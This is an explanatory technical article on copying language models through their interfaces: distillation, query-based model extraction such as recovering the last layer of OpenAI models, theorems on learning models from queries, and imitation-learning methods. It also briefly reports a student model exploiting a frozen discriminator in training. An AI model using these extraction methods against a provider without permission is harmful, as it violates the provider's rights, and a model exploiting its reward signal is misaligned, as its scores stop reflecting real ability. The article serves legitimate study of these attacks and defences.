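# Copying an AI system's capabilities through its interface: imitation, distillation and model extraction

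## What does it mean to copy an AI system through its interface?

Copying an AI system through its interface means building a second system that can do what the original does, using only the answers the original returns. Companies that sell access to language models let customers send text and read the reply. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 questions to a model, keeps the answers, and trains a smaller model on the question-answer pairs. The smaller model may then do better on questions of the same kind, including ones the customer never sent.

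Some experiments use only 1,000 queries or training examples. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of copying a model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, with a standard limit of 1,000 queries. *s1* (2025) presents a reasoning model whose training set was narrowed from 59,000 samples to 1,000. Each sample paired a question with a reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer) from a Google model.

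In this literature, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Security researchers, who treat the copying as an attack, call these models the victim and the surrogate.

### What the customer can see

The customer in the example has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. Services differ considerably in how much their outputs reveal. All of them return text, and some also return token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each candidate for the next word or word-piece is. Agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, may leave a log of their tool calls and intermediate files.

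Reasoning traces are a special case because providers know how useful they are to a copier. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that companies typically withhold the full trace from users. A customer may get a summary instead.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks levels of access to image classifiers by how much information the customer receives. At the lowest level, the customer learns only the most likely label. The next levels add a confidence score for that label, then scores for the top few labels, then scores for all of them. At the highest level, the customer receives the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. More access should generally make copying easier. Liu and colleagues worked near the lowest level, with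 only text.

### Parameters, outputs and abilities

Model extraction is the general term for using queries to rebuild a model's parameters, behaviour or abilities. These are different aims, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Nobody can recover the exact weights of a network built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, from inputs and outputs alone. Doubling everything that leads into one such unit and halving the weights that lead out of it changes the weights but not the network's behavior. Jagielski and colleagues explain that the most a copier can recover is a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every possible input. They achieved this for networks with a single hidden layer, given very precise numerical outputs.

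Commercial language models are far larger, and researchers have so far extracted only parts of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. That layer cannot answer questions on its own. It turns an internal list of perhaps 2,000 numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so the score lists cannot vary freely. Once enough of them have been collected, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists equals the width of the model, and a standard matrix decomposition then yields the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. The attack needed token probabilities and a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of it.

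Most copiers want to reproduce a system's behaviour, and much of the later literature relies on Jagielski and colleagues' distinction between fidelity and accuracy in doing so. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, right or wrong, while accuracy is how often the student is correct. A broader term for accuracy is capability, meaning the rate at which a system solves unseen tasks of a given kind. The two aims conflict whenever the teacher makes mistakes, because a faithful student must repeat them.

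Fidelity and capability can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A teacher model gets 60 questions right on a 100-question multiple-choice test. Student A gives the teacher's answer every time, so its fidelity is 100% and its capability is 60%. Student B gets 90 questions right, including 58 that the teacher got right and 32 that it missed. Student B and the teacher both miss the other eight questions that the teacher got wrong, but they choose different wrong options. Student B therefore agrees with the teacher on only 58 questions, so its fidelity is 58% even though its capability is 90%.

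Fidelity also depends on the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a teacher's labels for small pictures of clothing, changing only the random elements of training. The students matched the teacher on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fixing the random seeds barely helped. This gap might matter a lot to a copier who wants to find inputs that fool the original, but not to one who only wants to sort clothing.

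Label agreement doesn't work for free text, so researchers use a similarity score instead. Liu and colleagues used one that is near zero for unrelated texts. Training a student on only the answers extracted from the teacher's replies gave an average accuracy of 61.05% and a similarity of 0.073. Training on the complete replies gave 59.10% and 0.349. The small difference in accuracy might not appear again if the experiment were repeated. Similarity was much lower with the extracted answers because they had lost the teacher's way of writing.

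### Distillation, from compression to copying

Distillation, the usual way to produce a capable student model, means training the student on a teacher model's outputs. Engineers first used it to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that one small model can learn what a large collection of models has learned.

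Their idea was to train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot, and the teacher's probabilities record this. Since these numbers are often tiny, Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's raw score z for each class by a "temperature" T before converting the scores to probabilities:

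q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the raw scores for a handwritten digit are 6 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, and the student learns little beyond "this is a 2". At T = 4 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student also learns that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from such hints by removing every 3 from its training pictures. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 images of a 3 in the test. After they corrected one number in the student, it recognised 98.6% of them, though they chose the correction by looking at test performance, which inflates that figure. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to 3 when shown other digits.

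Language models need a further step, because they produce text one word at a time and there are far too many possible sentences to list. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, studied machine translation. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept one high-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. For German and English, the single translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, yet a student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000. This matters for copying because the student's training data is now plain text, which is what a public service sells.

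Inside a company, an engineer can give the student the teacher's full probabilities and even its internal activations. An outsider can use only what the interface returns, and pays for every query. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation within a company, or under a permissive licence, as authorised, and calls distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner adversarial. The label comes from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and it refers to the lack of permission rather than the technique. The Forum concedes that each method it lists also has benign uses.

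In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) formally describe an outsider who controls K accounts, sends T queries from each, and trains the student to minimise its average error over the K × T replies. K × T is the query budget. Fifty accounts with 20 questions each would supply the 1,000 pairs of the opening example without heavy use of any one account. Diao and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports of multi-account campaigns as a reason to study this case. They expect a copier to use the budget on one valuable skill, such as coding, because imitating a model's general helpfulness takes many more queries.

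Copying a model through its interface differs from stealing its weight files. Someone who steals the weights has the teacher model itself, with all its abilities and flaws, and doesn't need to train anything. Distillation produces a different model, often smaller and of another design, and its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

### Measuring how much came across

A raw test score cannot settle that, because the student could already do something before it met the teacher. A better measure is the share of the gap recovered:

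share of the gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student solves 40% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 70% afterwards, while the teacher solves 80%. The student has gained 30 of the 40 points that separated it from the teacher, so the share of the gap closed is 0.75. The share would be −0.1 if the student's score fell to 36% after training, and 1.1 if it rose to 84%, since the student would then score higher than the teacher.

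A result above 1 is possible. The copier may have removed the teacher's wrong answers before training, or training on the answers may have brought out abilities the student already had. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels consistently outperformed the weaker model. The formula here is modelled on that paper's "performance gap recovered", which instead measures from the weak teacher's score to the score the strong student reaches when trained on correct answers.

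Published scores are enough to do this calculation for some of the experiments above. In these cases, "before" means a comparable model trained without the teacher, which is a stricter baseline than an untrained student.

| Experiment | Without the teacher | Student | Teacher | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, test errors (Hinton and colleagues) | 146 | 74 | 67 | 0.91 |
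| Speech recognition, frame accuracy (Hinton and colleagues) | 58.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 0.86 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy (Jagielski and colleagues) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 84.2% | 0.09 |

The teachers in the two experiments had different advantages over their students, and some advantages are much harder to pass on than others, so the photograph result doesn't show that distillation had stopped working. In the speech experiment, teacher and student learned from the same recordings, and the teacher did better because it averaged ten models. The photograph teacher had learned from a billion private pictures, and the student saw its labels for about 130,000 pictures.

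The measure has other limits. It covers only the tasks in the test, so a student with a share of 0.75 in mathematics may have learned nothing about law and become worse at French. It is also unstable when the teacher's lead is small. If the student starts at 40% and the teacher scores 42%, a rise to 43% gives the student a share of 1.5. Finally, the share can't be calculated without the student's score before training, which is missing from the table in which Liu and colleagues rank their six methods. With the simplest method, accuracy was 60.70% after 100 queries and 61.10% after 1,000, so the student probably had much of the ability before training.

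A gain after training doesn't prove that the teacher was the source. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) re-examined how s1's accuracy changes with the amount of text it may write before answering. Models showed the same pattern with or without distillation, mainly because of the cap on length.

### Two kinds of copier

An AI agent can also copy another system on its own, without training a model. It tries inputs, watches what happens, and writes a program that behaves the same way. *RevengeBench* (2026) tested twelve coding agents on this task, using 75 game-playing programs as targets. The agent watches the hidden program play and can design opponents to draw out informative moves, then submits its own version.

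Other benchmarks use ordinary software. In *SpecFirst* (2026), the agent gets a program's documentation and a file it can run but not read. In *SWE-Recreation* (Ding, 2026), it has only the screen, a pointer and a keyboard, as a human user would. These targets are small enough to rewrite as code, which is hardly true of a large language model, so the results bear more on copying a procedure than on copying a model's general ability. The scoring also leans towards fidelity. In *SpecFirst*, the rebuilt program has to behave like the original on hidden tests, including reproducing any bugs those tests touch.

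## Can a system be worked out from its answers alone?

For some systems, a handful of answers settles everything the system will ever do. The logistic model, a simple and widely used classifier, is one of them. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + ... + w_d x_d + β)))

A copier who receives p can recover the total by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

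Take an invented spam filter with two inputs, the number of links in a message and the number of earlier messages from the same sender. Three queries are enough:

| Links (x₁) | Earlier messages (x₂) | Probability of spam | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 |

The first row gives β = −1. The second gives w₁ + β = 1, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −1. The copier can now work out the filter's answer for a message with three links from someone who has written four times before. The score is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have worked because they lie on one line, so the third equation follows from the other two.

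Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on public data sets and then extracted them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, that cost less than ten cents, regardless of how much data the original was trained on. Small neural networks can't be solved for directly, so the researchers fitted a copy numerically. They needed about 54,100 queries on average before the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Decision trees sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits, and the confidence score often identifies the branch an input ended up in. The copier can therefore find the splits by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the score changes. When the service returned only labels, some models took up to 100 times more queries.

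### A secret that queries will not find

Agreement on every input tested does not prove that a copy is exact. Tramèr and colleagues estimated agreement over the whole input space by trying 10,000 random inputs. The same test would almost certainly find no difference between a program that always answers "no" and one that answers "no" to everything except one secret 128-bit string.

More queries would hardly help. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits, so a copier who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The copier also can't learn from a "no" how close a guess was.

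The copier could work out how the spam filter would treat untried messages from three answers only because they knew the filter was a logistic model. Without that knowledge, the three answers would have been compatible with any behaviour on the fourth message. Answers alone establish nothing certain about an untried input. For example, they can't rule out that a language model has an ability that appears only after a password nobody has tried.

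How much this matters depends on what the copier wants. The program that always answers "no" is a perfectly good copy for anyone except someone looking for the secret string, who would find it useless.

### Learning a machine from queries and counterexamples

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, shows what a copier can learn when they know a system's general form but not its size. It applies to finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

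The learner may make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects.

The learner keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column for an ending, and each cell records the machine's answer to the two joined together. The learner treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state until it finds an ending that gives them different answers. Before proposing a machine, it extends every known state by every symbol, and any new row becomes a new state.

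A lamp with a single button makes a simple two-state machine. The symbol p means "press" and w means "wait". The lamp starts off, and "accept" means that it ends up on. The table starts with one column, for the empty ending:

| Beginning | Lamp afterwards |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | off |
| p | on |
| w | off |
| pp | off |
| pw | on |

The learner first asks about the empty string, p and w. Waiting leaves the lamp off, as at the start, so it needs no new state. Pressing turns the lamp on, which makes a second state. The learner then asks about pp and pw. Neither produces a new row, so it proposes a machine with two states in which p switches between them and w does nothing. An equivalence query would confirm that this machine is correct.

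Suppose the lamp also has a faulty timer that turns it on after three waits in a row. All five answers in the table would be the same, and so would the proposal. A reply to the equivalence query might then give the counterexample www. The learner adds w, ww and www as rows and runs into a contradiction, because the lamp is off both at the start and after ww, but one more wait turns it on only after ww. Adding a column for the ending w separates the two, and a column for ww then separates w from the start.

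Every counterexample adds at least one new state to the table, so identifying a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The number of membership queries grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power) with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

A commercial service answers membership queries but doesn't show a copier where the copy is wrong. The program with the 128-bit secret, itself a finite automaton with only 130 states, shows how much this matters. The learner would first propose the program that always answers "no". A single counterexample would reveal the secret string, and the learner could then work out the rest of the automaton with tens of thousands of ordinary queries. Without that counterexample, the learner has to guess the string.

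Angluin's substitute was to test the proposal on random strings. If it matches the system on all 300 strings tested, the copier can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of strings drawn the same way, but can no longer be certain that it is right on every string.

### What the scores of a language model reveal

The outputs of commercial language models have a structure that a copier can use, even though the models are not finite automata with a few hundred states. The last layer is a matrix that turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. The scores therefore have relatively few independent directions, a property mathematicians call low-rank. Carlini and colleagues used this property against ada and babbage.

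They had to reconstruct the scores first, since OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The researchers used the setting for adjusting scores to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the known boost. They repeated this until they had scores for the full vocabulary on one prompt, then did the same for many prompts. For babbage, the attack took just under 40 million queries and cost $12. It would still have worked with the probabilities hidden, as long as customers could adjust scores. With only the chosen token visible, the researchers' best method needed 3.7 queries per score.

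The attack showed that ada has a width h of 1,024 and babbage has a width of 2,048. Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not extract the full last layer of either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

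None of this copies a capability, because the layers before the last one do all the work of processing a question and forming a reply. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer's matrix, W, holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see "no obvious methodology" for going further, because the earlier layers are not linear and the simple algebra no longer works.

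### Theorems about copying a whole model

A copier might ignore the layers and try to learn the model's behaviour as a table, as Angluin's learner does. Each row would stand for the beginning of a text and each column for a possible continuation, and each cell would hold a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a table is far too big to fill in, but if it has low rank, a few rows are enough to reconstruct all the others.

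Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that a copier can efficiently reproduce a model from its answers alone. They assume that the table of probabilities has rank S, so that each row is a weighted sum of at most S others. The copier may submit any beginning and receives a random continuation, which is close to what a text-completion service provides. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with S, the size of the vocabulary, the length of the text and the accuracy required. The copy is within a chosen total variation distance η of the original, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any set of texts differ by at most η.

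The algorithm finds a small set of reference beginnings and describes every other beginning as a mixture of them. To write text, it updates the mixture after each symbol. Small errors in the mixture's weights would multiply over a long text, so it also corrects the mixture at every step.

The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early type of language model that moves at random between a limited number of hidden states, but not modern language models. A children's story and a tax form have almost no likely continuations in common, so neither one's row in the probability table can help to reconstruct the other's. The table's rank is therefore about as large as the number of different texts.

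Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables built from the models' scores do have approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. These scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant. The researchers could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

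The columns of this table need some care. Each one combines a continuation f with a possible next token z, and the entry for a beginning h is

L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | h followed by f) − the average of log P(· | h followed by f) over all tokens

Carlini and colleagues relied on the low rank of the table of scores directly after each prompt, which follows from the shape of the last layer. Here the table also includes the scores after every continuation of the prompt. The models' design does not guarantee that this larger table has low rank, so its rank has to be measured.

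An invented example with rank 2 shows why the property is so useful. The copier has complete rows for beginnings A and B and wants the row for C:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 | ? |

Column 1 shows that C contains half of A, and column 2 then shows that C also contains half of B, so the missing entry must be 2. The copier has learned how the model continues from C without asking it, much as three answers were enough for the spam filter.

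The same researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), use this to build a learning algorithm in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They prove that if the table is close enough to rank d, the algorithm can produce a copy close to the original in total variation with a polynomial number of queries. They assume the copier can submit any sequence and see the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.

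The algorithm replaces Angluin's teacher with a check that the copier can carry out alone. It samples text from the original and compares the original's scores along that text with those the copy predicts. Where the scores differ, the continuation is a counterexample and becomes a new column. This can happen only about d times at each position in the text (up to logarithmic factors), because each counterexample reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional space.

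This method would not work on sampled text without scores. If two tokens have probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion, no sample of practical size will distinguish them, but their logarithms differ a great deal, and the error can become serious once the algorithm adds and scales rows. Learning from samples alone also faces a more general obstacle. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a "noisy parity", in which each label records whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd or even sum, and some labels are flipped at random. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can recover the subset from random examples.

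The theorem is consistent with the example of the 128-bit secret. Closeness in total variation concerns text that the original is likely to produce, so a copy may still be completely wrong about sequences the original would almost never produce, including unusual user prompts that it might never have generated itself.

A more serious problem is that real models may not fit the assumption. Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. The proof only works if the error falls as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large C. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but still describe their result as the first complete learning guarantee for something that plausibly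 resembles a modern language model. That seems fair as a description of the structure, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the model they measured.

They also ran a simplified version on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy wrote this mostly grammatical but nonsensical sentence about a baby bear: "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

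### When the interface hides most of the scores

Golowich and colleagues assume access that few services offer. Providers typically return log-probabilities for only the top 5 or 20 tokens, if they return any. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate what a copier cannot determine from these partial answers.

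They consider all the probability distributions that fit the visible scores and ask how far apart two of them can be. In the harder case, the service returns the raw scores of the top K tokens out of a vocabulary of V. The copier knows that no hidden token scores higher than τ, the lowest visible score, but each could score anything below it. With Z as the sum of exp(score) over the visible tokens, the greatest possible total variation distance is

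U = (V − K) exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) exp(τ))

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, two of which are visible, with exp(score) values of 8 and 2. Each of the three hidden tokens can have a value from 0 to 2, so their combined probability can be anywhere from 0 to 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.375. If the service had returned probabilities instead, say 0.76 and 0.19, the copier would know that the hidden tokens' probabilities add up to 0.05, but not how that total is divided among the three.

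Nie and colleagues measured the uncertainty, U, on a small Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. U averaged 0.908 with the top 20 raw scores visible and was still 0.809 with the top 100. With log-probabilities for the top 20 instead, it fell to 0.176. Many commercial services return log-probabilities, so 0.176 is the more relevant figure for them, although the paper's main result is 0.908.

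Both numbers describe the answer to a single query. A copier who can raise the scores of chosen tokens, as Carlini and colleagues did, can make hidden tokens appear in the answers one group at a time. The low-rank structure might also let a copier fill in hidden scores from answers to other prompts. Nie and colleagues leave open how much a copier could recover by combining answers in these ways.

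Truncation removes the complete list of scores that Golowich and colleagues' theorem requires. It doesn't affect Liu and Moitra's theorem, in which the copier needs only text, but that theorem assumes a kind of model that no large provider sells. So no theorem currently covers a modern language model behind a typical commercial interface.

### An exact copy and a useful one

Nie and colleagues trained a Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%, and used it as the teacher. The students started as the same model without that training. Some learned from the teacher's scores on the test's practice questions, and others learned from 2,000 solutions the teacher wrote.

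| What the student learned from | Divergence from the teacher on ordinary text | Mathematics score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores on the questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 0.12 |
| All scores on the questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 0.56 |
| Written solutions | 0.48 | 43.0% | 0.96 |

A student whose probabilities matched the teacher's exactly would have a divergence of zero. The students that learned from written solutions had by far the highest divergence, yet they recovered nearly all of the teacher's ability. The other students had seen the teacher's scores on the questions but never the steps of a solution, and much of the skill in mathematics lies in those steps. The gap between the two groups was narrower in programming, where students that saw the scores recovered a little under half of the teacher's lead and those that learned from its written programs recovered all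 of it.

These conditions favoured the copier because teacher and student started from the same model and the teacher had only one new skill. The experiment still shows that hiding scores protects the teacher's exact probabilities much better than its abilities, since the answers are more valuable to a copier than the scores.

Nobody has proved the minimum number of answers needed to make a useful copy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, studied a service that adds random noise to its scores and calculated the minimum number of repeated queries needed to recover the true scores for one input. They stress that extraction is a different problem. A copier collects answers to many different inputs, and the student model applies what it learns from one input to others, so the minimum for each input does not establish a minimum for extraction.

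## How is a model trained to imitate a system it can only query?

The copier has to choose questions, collect the teacher's replies, clean them up, train the student on them, and test it on questions it has not seen. The easiest way to get questions is to reuse existing ones. Liu and colleagues built a pool of 100,000 prompts to compare six copying methods. Real requests to chatbots make up 80% of the pool, and the rest come from eleven public data sets on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. They removed the reference answers from those data sets so the student could learn only from the teacher's replies.

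Some methods generate new questions while querying the teacher. QEDKS, one of the six, expanded three seed questions into 498 template-based questions and 499 follow-ups to the teacher's earlier answers. Follow-ups let a copier explore one subject in depth. For example, a reply about a tax allowance might lead to a question about who qualifies for it.

Collecting the replies is simpler. Liu and colleagues set the teacher's temperature to zero, so it always picked the most likely next token, and capped each reply at 1,536 tokens.

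The copier can then filter the replies, discarding wrong ones where a question has a checkable answer. Agent logs need more careful filtering. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to adapt a program to a new version of a software library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, makes a smaller fix, and runs all the tests again. Luo and colleagues would remove incidental details and code specific to that program, but keep the pattern of diagnosis, checking and recovery. Keeping only the final fix would lose the log's one demonstration of how the teacher recovers from a mistake.

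### Raising the probability of the teacher's words

Most copiers then use supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to reproduce example responses. If x is a question, y is the teacher's reply, and q_θ(y | x) is the probability that a student with weights θ gives to the whole reply, training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −average of log q_θ(y | x) over all question-reply pairs

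This is the same as maximising the student's log-probability of the teacher's replies. Since the student writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens:

log q_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log q_θ(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_{t−1})

Suppose the teacher's reply has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole reply has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02, most of which comes from the first token. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.26.

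Kim and Rush used this approach for translation, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call it the de facto standard for copying from text. Training can also require few computing resources. Liu and colleagues used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the student's original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them.

For the final test, they removed every prompt from the pool that matched a test question, ignoring capitalization and spacing. But five of their six tests come from data sets whose practice questions are in the pool. On those five, the student faced new questions of a familiar kind, which is easier than facing an unfamiliar kind of task.

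### How small mistakes add up

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's previous tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues from its own text. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose a student solving a word problem wrongly writes that 17 × 6 = 112. If the teacher's replies never contained such an error, the student has no example of how to continue after one.

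*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a student can perform than its teacher. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the student departs from the teacher with probability ε per step in situations the teacher would reach. The student's expected total penalty then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the student has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

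With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 bad steps. The student has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake, and if it never recovers from the first one, it takes an average of 4.9 bad steps, about half the bound. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that average almost fourfold, to 18.8.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student attempts the task, and the trainer queries the teacher for the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The trainer adds these corrections to the existing data, trains the student on everything, and repeats. The extra loss then grows as uTε, apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds, where u is the most loss one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same error rate gives 0.1 bad steps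 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε is the error rate in the situations the student reaches, which may be harder to learn than those the teacher reaches. When a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. DAgger also requires more queries. To use it on a language model, a copier would have to send the student's unfinished replies to the teacher in every round and ask how to continue them.

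Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation often avoids the quadratic penalty. Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, ε, but a demonstration with 100 steps contains ten times as many examples as one with 10 steps. A student that applies the same rule at every step can learn from all of them, so its error rate per step should fall as the demonstrations get longer.

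For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the student's expected shortfall is at most about

R × log |Π| / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of rules the student could learn, and R is the largest total reward a task can give. The length of the task doesn't appear. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 for a task of any length. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly, as with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also show that DAgger-style corrections can't improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions.

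The result requires training on log-probabilities, as supervised fine-tuning does. It also assumes that the student could learn the teacher's behaviour, which is doubtful when a model with 8 billion parameters copies one with 70 billion. If the teacher's choices are partly random, the guarantee is weaker, and the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. So plain imitation doesn't necessarily fail on long tasks, but a small student trained on few demonstrations may still drift from the teacher's behaviour.

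### Learning from the student's own attempts

In on-policy training, the student learns from text it wrote itself, which is meant to prevent drift. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can use them to check each of the student's tokens, but a copier who sees only the teacher's text needs another source of feedback.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model to provide it. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each reply a single score, D. Its loss on a pair of replies to the same prompt is

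−log σ(D(teacher's reply) − D(student's reply)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The discriminator's loss is 0.69 if both replies get the same score and 0.13 if the teacher's reply scores two points higher. The student's reward is the score of its own reply. The student writes several replies to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The discriminator then trains on the new replies, and the cycle repeats.

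The teacher has to answer each prompt only once, so GAD needs far fewer queries than DAgger would. However, the student gets less specific feedback, which indicates that a reply looked unlike the teacher's but not how the teacher would have recovered from the mistake.

Chi and colleagues collected replies from GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts. They compared GAD with plain imitation by having another model, GPT-4o, score the students' replies to 500 new prompts. The teacher scored 51.7:

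| Student | Before training | Plain imitation | GAD | Share recovered by imitation | Share recovered by GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 0.35 | 1.24 |

GAD did better with every student, though the margin was small for the two Llama models. The share of 1.24 means little, because the teacher's lead over that student was only 1.7 points. The scores are based on GPT-4o's ratings of chat replies, which don't measure how often the student solves a problem. Chi and colleagues saved each student every 50 training steps and reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with replies of acceptable length, which may have inflated the results.

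Plain imitation lowered the scores of all three Qwen students on Dolly, a separate set of instructions, while GAD raised them. A toy experiment suggests one reason. The teacher's output distribution had several peaks, but the student's could have only one. Plain imitation made the student spread its probability across all the outputs, because the log-probability loss heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something the teacher wrote. GAD made the student concentrate on outputs it could reproduce well. A small student that can't match everything a large teacher does may do better by concentrating this way.

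Adversarial training is also fragile. When Chi and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and produced replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training, the 7B Qwen student scored 49.0, slightly below plain imitation.

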